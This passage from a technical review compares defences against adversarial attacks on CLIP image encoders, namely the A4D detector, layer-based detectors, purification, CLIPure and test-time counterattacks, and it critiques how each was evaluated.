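4. Compute the same weighted sum for each new picture. A high score suggests an attack.

On one graphics card, this takes about 0.009 seconds per picture.

The tests covered four classifiers and seven attacks. Five of the attacks, including PGD, AutoAttack and Square Attack, had a budget of 8/255. The other two, Carlini–Wagner (CW) and DeepFool, search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Square Attack uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random attacked picture scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

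| Classifier | PGD | AutoAttack | Square | CW | DeepFool | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.7% | 99.8% | 93.6% | 78.0% | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| ResNet34 | 98.0% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| DeiT-Small | 98.2% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 77.3% | 78.6% | 92.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.4% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 62.8% | 63.5% | 85.0% |

The developers report no error rates at a fixed threshold, which a user of the detector would need. They can be estimated roughly by assuming that the scores of clean and attacked pictures follow normal curves of equal width. On Wide-ResNet, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures would then catch about 99% of PGD attacks but only 28% of DeepFool attacks. If one upload in a thousand is an attack, that threshold would also produce about 50 false alarms for every attack uploaded.

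The developers attribute the weak results on CW and DeepFool to the shape of the perturbations, which follow the edges in the picture and look less like noise. Their size probably matters too, since both attacks search for the smallest change that works. Much simpler tools also did well on the noisier attacks. A wavelet-based noise estimator scored 97.4% on PGD and 97.7% on AutoAttack with Wide-ResNet, but only about 50% on CW and DeepFool, so CLIP adds most on the attacks whose perturbations look least like noise.

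A4D is also sensitive to how its prompts are worded. The prompt "A noisy image" hardly separated clean from attacked pictures, although it means nearly the same as "An image with noise". The developers picked the prompts by hand based on how well they worked on validation pictures, and they chose the weighting method on a set that included attacked pictures. The figures they used for that choice are the same as those in the DeiT-Small row, so that row is not an independent test. This probably had little effect on the result, because two of the three alternative weighting methods came within 1.5 points of the chosen one on average.

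### Attacks that A4D did not face

All seven attacks targeted a classifier's output rather than CLIP's own embedding, and none came from an attacker who knew about the detector.

The formula for the score suggests how much these omissions matter. Let z be the picture's embedding and t_j the embedding of prompt j, both scaled to length 1. If m_j and d_j are the mean and standard deviation from step 2 and v_j is the weight from step 3, then the score is

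s = Σ_j v_j · ( z · t_j − m_j ) / d_j = a · z + b

where a is the sum of the vectors v_j t_j / d_j, and b collects the constants. The ten prompts thus reduce to one direction, a, and A4D is a linear head on CLIP's embedding.

If a product uses the same CLIP encoder as A4D, a picture whose embedding matches that of a clean photograph gets the same A4D score as the photograph and passes. If the product uses a different encoder, the attacker has to mislead that encoder while keeping the A4D score below a threshold, which is a much weaker requirement than matching a whole CLIP embedding. The published results therefore support A4D as a filter against attackers who don't try to evade it, but don't show how well it would work against attackers who do.

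### Detectors that look for unusual embeddings

A4D checks for a shift in a known direction. Other detectors, such as Openmax, flag anything far from natural pictures. They are unlikely to detect a well-matched embedding, because such embeddings looked natural in the 2016 outlier tests.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* reports that an attacker can bring an input's embedding closer to a target than any natural input comes. A defender could therefore flag images whose embeddings are unusually close to a caption's, though an attacker could avoid this by aiming for an ordinary level of similarity.

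In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) looked for traces of an attack in the inner layers of a face encoder. The encoder had 16 blocks of layers, and after each block they measured the distance from a photograph's activations to a typical vector for each of 500 people. A small neural network then used these 8,000 distances to classify the photograph as natural or attacked.

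They trained the detectors only on output-level attacks, then tested them on feature adversaries like those of 2016, with pixel changes of at most 5, 7 or 10 levels out of 255. Each run stopped as soon as a nearest-neighbour rule returned the wrong person, or the chosen person if the attack was targeted. About 96% of these attacks succeeded. The attacks also worked when the system had to decide whether two photographs show the same person. With changes of at most 5 levels, targeted attacks raised the share of mismatched pairs it accepted from 4.0% to 92.8%.

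At the largest budget, the detector with the highest AUROC on targeted attacks (98.0%) scored only 46.7% on untargeted ones, slightly worse than guessing. Another detector had the highest AUROC on untargeted attacks (70.0%) and scored 97.2% on targeted ones, so it would have been the better choice.

The untargeted attacks were harder to detect, probably because their stopping rule left the embedding only just across the boundary to another person. An attack that pushes the embedding as far as possible would leave a larger trace. The good results on targeted attacks don't contradict the 2016 outlier tests, which examined only the matched layer, while this detector could use differences in all 16 blocks. Massoli and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and could try to match the inner layers too.

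### Compression, noise and denoising

Cleaning an image before encoding it has much the same effect as changing the encoder. It can defeat a perturbation made for the encoder alone, but an attacker who knows the cleaning step can target the cleaning step and encoder together.

JPEG compression takes little computation and may remove the perturbation along with other fine detail. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacks that took compression into account still succeeded in 88% and 94% of cases. Attacks in the same study also evaded a detector that checks whether a picture's embedding stays consistent when the picture is slightly altered.

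In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) tested two other methods that need little computation against PGD attacks on CLIP's classifications in 16 datasets. At an attack budget of 1/255, average accuracy was 2.7% without a defence. Adding random noise four times as large as the attack raised it only to 3.9%. Combining the results for nine flipped or cropped versions of each image raised it to 33.3%, but required running the encoder on every version. At a budget of 4/255, this second method's accuracy was only 7.8%.

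A more powerful approach uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. DiffPure adds noise to the received picture to drown out the perturbation, then has the diffusion model remove both. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) list its accuracy under AutoAttack as 71.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 44.4% on ImageNet at 4/255. DiffPure took 2.22 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, about 6,200 times as long as classification with CLIP. The choice of generative model also matters, since accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures was only 31.2% when they replaced DiffPure's model with part of the picture generator DALL-E 2.

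### CLIPure

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this extra computation by cleaning the embedding instead of the picture. Their method, CLIPure, repeatedly adjusts the embedding towards where natural embeddings are more likely to lie. It works on the embedding's direction, because length doesn't affect CLIP's classifications. One version, CLIPure-Diff, estimates this likelihood with a diffusion model for CLIP embeddings. The other, CLIPure-Cos, uses only the cosine similarity between the embedding and the text "a photo of a.", with no class name. CLIPure-Diff took about 28 times as long as ordinary classification with CLIP, and CLIPure-Cos took 1.14 times as long.

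Zhang and colleagues originally reported that CLIPure-Cos had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255. In the current version of the paper, they explain that these figures were wrong because a software setting had stopped the attack from using gradients through the cleaning step. In the corrected tests, Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced CLIPure-Cos's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.32%. CLIPure-Diff kept an average accuracy of about 60% on 13 datasets under Square Attack, but only 0.1% under an attack that took the cleaning into account.

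They also worked out why CLIPure-Cos had classified unaltered pictures so well. Its steps were far too large, so one step swung the embedding to the side and the next swung it back. After an even number of steps, the embedding pointed in nearly its original direction, so the method had cleaned very little.

Some of the corrected paper is still unreliable. It reports that two adversarially fine-tuned encoders, TeCoA and FARE, did hardly better than ordinary CLIP under Square Attack. But it also gives both encoders an accuracy of about 73% on clean pictures, almost exactly the same as ordinary CLIP, while an earlier table lists them at 54.2% and 61.1%. The researchers may have tested ordinary CLIP instead by mistake. The closing summary also still calls CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust", despite the 0.1% result.

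Even without the software error, CLIPure could not have stopped an exact embedding match. It receives only the embedding, so it cleans the altered picture's and the target's in the same way. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) shows that an attack can survive in the embedding. When a generator made new pictures from attacked ImageBind embeddings, a classifier gave 62% of them the attacker's chosen label and none the correct one.

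### Adding a second perturbation

Xing and colleagues propose test-time counterattacks (TTC), which counter the attacker's perturbation with another one. They found that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked picture less than that of a clean picture, but larger noise moves it disproportionately far, a pattern they call "false stability". The noise test on Imagenette showed a similar pattern.

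For a received picture x and random noise n of up to 4/255, TTC computes

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If τ is at least 0.2, the embedding has moved about as much as a clean picture's would, and TTC classifies the noisy picture. If τ is lower, TTC uses PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from f(x), within a budget of 4/255. It then averages the perturbations from all the steps, giving more weight to later ones, and classifies the resulting picture. The method needs no labels or training.

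Xing and colleagues used two steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255. The table gives CLIP's accuracy.

| Attack budget and defence | 16 datasets, unaltered | 16 datasets, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255, none | 61.5% | 2.7% | 59.7% | 1.2% |
| 1/255, TTC with two steps | 59.8% | 39.2% | 49.4% | 38.4% |
| 4/255, none | 61.5% | 0.1% | 59.7% | 0.0% |
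| 4/255, TTC with five steps | 56.0% | 20.6% | 34.0% | 12.7% |

The five-step version lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures by 26 points, a larger loss than the averages show. An 11-point gain on EuroSAT, the satellite images, also raises those averages, but random noise alone produced the same gain, so it can't be attributed to the counterattack. A user who doesn't know the attacker's budget also has to guess the number of steps, and Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three.

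TTC can also run on an adversarially fine-tuned encoder. It raised FARE's accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9%, but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%. Xing and colleagues think that fine-tuning makes an encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, and that the counterattack therefore has less effect on the embedding.

The TTC paper gives no running times, but the number of passes through the encoder can be roughly counted from the procedure. Ordinary classification takes one forward pass. TTC takes two for a picture that passes the noise test. For a suspicious picture, it takes about four forward and two backward passes if it runs two steps, or about seven forward and five backward if it runs five. That is far less compute than DiffPure needs, but more than most of the other methods here.

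Unlike CLIPure, TTC could work against an exact match, because it tests how the encoder responds to small changes in the received picture, and that response can differ between two pictures with the same embedding. Xing and colleagues tested TTC only against attacks on CLIP's classifications, so whether it helps in practice is unknown. Pushing an embedding away from the attacker's target also may not restore the original embedding.

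### Attackers who know the defence

A defence is robust on a picture only if no perturbation within the budget defeats it. A test with a fixed attack tries one perturbation, which the attacker chose because it worked on the undefended system. If that perturbation fails, others may still succeed, so the test can overstate the protection but not understate it. In the main TTC experiments, the attacker had all of CLIP's weights but didn't know that the user would add a counterattack.

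Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on TTC but report no results for it. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a rival defence based on altered copies of the picture, tested both methods at 4/255 against attacks designed for them. Both lost most of their robustness, but ATAC kept significantly more than TTC and took significantly longer to attack.

An evaluation can also fail when the attacker is supposed to have full access to the model, as CLIPure's did. Its original results already contained a warning sign. On a dataset of car models, CLIPure-Diff was slightly more accurate under attacks at 4/255 than at 2/255, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Zhang and colleagues first attributed this to randomness in the diffusion model. They later noted that a gradient-free attack would have exposed the problem, because such an attack should not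 do better than one with full access.

Results against fixed attacks are more informative when the attacker really can't adapt, as with a universal pattern published before the defence existed.
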